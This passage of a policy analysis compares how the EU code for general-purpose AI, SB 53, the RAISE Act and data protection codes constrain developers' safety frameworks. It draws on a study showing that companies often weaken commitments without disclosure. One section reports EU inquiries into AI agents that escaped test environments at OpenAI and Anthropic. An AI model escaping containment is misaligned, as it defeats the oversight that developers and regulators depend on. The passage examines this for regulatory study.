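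The safety chapter settles some questions that SB 53 leaves open. It names four dangers that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the signatory defines tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory then decides which risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the model's risks acceptable.

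Each signatory sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the term remains open. The signatory must justify those criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public sees less than the AI Office does. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the code.

The code does seem to have widened what companies cover. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but in March 2026 the company added early risk tiers for it to its compliance framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reproduces in full the changelog that records this addition.

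### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

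In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests that summer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.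 For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters in October that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Italian site Punto Informatico expected this broad reading to lead to the first legal fights over the Act.

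On the official's reading, the Act applies only after a model escapes. It can then require the company to report the escape and fix the problem, but it is hard to see how it required precautions beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under that theory, the Act would have required precautions, but the theory is harder to reconcile with the exemption. California's framework law avoids this problem because it expressly covers a company's internal use of its models.

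The Commission also has to check whether the companies' answers are true. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information risks a fine only if someone notices the error.

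### Codes under EU data protection law

The EU's data protection regulation takes the approach closest to Braithwaite's. The national authority approves an industry's code, and any amendment to it, only if the code complies with the regulation and contains adequate safeguards. An accredited body, such as SCOPE Europe, monitors the code. It must act against members that break the code, suspending or excluding them where appropriate, and must tell the authority what it did and why. The authority can fine a monitoring body that fails to do so.

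| | Who writes the text that binds the company | Who can reject it as too weak | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | Nobody | The attorney general, by suing |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | Possibly the new office, through its rules | The new office; the attorney general seeks penalties |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Experts convened by the Commission; each signatory writes its own framework | The AI Office, by ordering changes | The AI Office |
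| Approved data protection code | An industry association | The data protection authority | An accredited body, and the authority above it |

This arrangement would be hard to transfer to AI safety today. A monitoring body needs a shared text, but twelve developers each have their own framework. Approval is also slow. Belgium's authority approved the cloud computing code three years after the regulation took effect, and an AI developer might have replaced its models several times in that period. Data protection authorities also start with a statute that defines health data and most of the other important terms, while no authority has an equivalent definition of a dangerous level of help with biology.

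### A number becomes "significant uplift"

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once novices who use its model succeed at a harmless laboratory task at least twice as often as novices who use ordinary internet search. In tests of a new model, novices succeed 45% of the time with the model and 20% of the time with search, so the safeguards apply. On 1 March the developer replaces the twofold threshold with "significant uplift" and decides that this result isn't significant. It releases the model on 10 March without the safeguards.

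SB 53 allows the company to make the change. Replacing the number is almost certainly a material modification, so the company must publish the new text with a justification by 31 March. Nobody has the power to reject the justification, and a sentence explaining that the science of testing is immature would probably be enough.

The company is most open to challenge over its release on 10 March, when its website still showed the old threshold. The attorney general could argue that the framework a company must obey is the one it has published, so the release broke the law. The company would reply that the statute expressly allows 30 days for publication. The statute's text does not settle the matter. If the state won, the company would pay at most $1 million for a single violation.

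After 31 March, the state would have to prove that a 2.25-fold increase is "significant". The company's former threshold would be useful evidence, since its experts had once thought a doubling called for action. The company could answer that it changed the threshold because those experts had learned more.

| Regime | May the company make the change? | What it must do | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
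| Seoul commitments | Yes | Publish the change and the reasons | Nobody with any authority |
| Deception law | Yes, if it stops advertising the old threshold | Avoid misleading the public about its practice | The FTC or a state, if a claim is false |
| SB 53 | Yes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The attorney general, but only over compliance or false statements |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably, unless the new office makes a rule against it | Follow the framework it publishes | The new office or the attorney general |
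| EU code, as a signatory | Only if a measurable test stands behind the phrase | Explain the change in a changelog and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days | The AI Office |
| Approved data protection code | No, because a member cannot rewrite the code | Ask the association to propose an amendment | The data protection authority |

The European code leaves the company less room than the other AI regimes do, but the company could still raise its numerical threshold from two to three and explain that the earlier figure was too cautious. The new model would then fall below the threshold, which would still be measurable. The AI Office could challenge the change only by arguing that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk, which is hard to show. A requirement to be exact prevents a company from hiding a decision behind vague wording, but the decision may still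 be a bad one.

### Did frameworks become vaguer after SB 53?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them an incentive to make those promises easier to keep, and the incentive grows with the penalty. In an earlier example, an exact safety promise brought in $10 million a year and a vague one $7 million, with an 8% annual chance of a lapse. If the only cost of a lapse were SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the exact promise would still be worth $9.92 million, so the company would have almost no reason to be vague. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue instead faced a European fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the exact promise would be worth $5.2 million, less than the vague one. The pressure towards vague wording should therefore be stronger in Europe, where the code counters it by requiring measurable tiers.

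The best evidence on what companies have done comes from Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu recorded whether the company had strengthened, weakened, removed or kept each commitment, and whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

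When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it out of the framework 75% of the time. In their accounts of the revisions, they did not clearly identify 64% of all material changes. That figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general area of a change counts as identifying it. Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them. By the stricter measure, they did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

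SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and six of the revisions fall on each side of that date.

| | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed commitments that companies weakened, removed or moved | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| Changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

The silence figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. The first two differences are in opposite directions and small enough to be due to chance. Companies added more than twice as many new commitments after the law took effect, but 57 of the 121 came from a single revision by Meta. The law may have caused some of the increase, since it lists ten subjects and should therefore lead to longer frameworks.

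These figures measure weakening and silence, not vagueness. A company can weaken a promise and keep it exact, as Microsoft did by reviewing its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Zhu also used language models to do the first round of coding and to check it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether a company had announced it.

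Two companies removed specific numbers from their codes, one before the date and one after. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed the bill, Google DeepMind dropped its example of a twofold acceleration in research. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a rule that required a full assessment when a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

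The voluntary frameworks are also only partly the right documents to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate ones for the law. Zhu traced one change that is relevant to the prediction. Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for security audits to include sample-based checks of whether controls worked and testing by expert attackers "renowned" in their industry. Version 3.0 left this out. The nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework, which states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The commitment became shorter and vaguer as it moved into the document that the law makes binding. Anthropic's reasons are unknown, and a single case can't show a pattern, but the change fits the prediction.

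The clearest before-and-after comparison is probably xAI, which kept one framework. It published a version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and another on 30 June 2026. The December version allowed a model's release only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June version replaced this with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that incorporate a margin of security. That wording closely resembles the European code's, so xAI may have been adapting to that code rather than protecting itself from SB 53. Either way, readers could check the old criterion against a test score but cannot check the new one. Zhu counted 24 weakened or removed commitments in that revision and 10 strengthened ones.

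Zhu found no published explanation for xAI's changes, but may have overlooked one. If none exists, xAI appears to have missed SB 53's 30-day deadline for a justification. This assumes that xAI and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue, which is very likely because the group includes the social network X. The attorney general has announced no action over the changes.

A company can meet the deadline with a justification that explains why its framework changed but doesn't list what changed. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes, by Zhu's strict measure. The company published a redline, a copy that marks every edit, for five other revisions. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, in a form that readers can check against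 the text. A company could still replace a number with "significant uplift", but it would have to list the replacement as a weakening.
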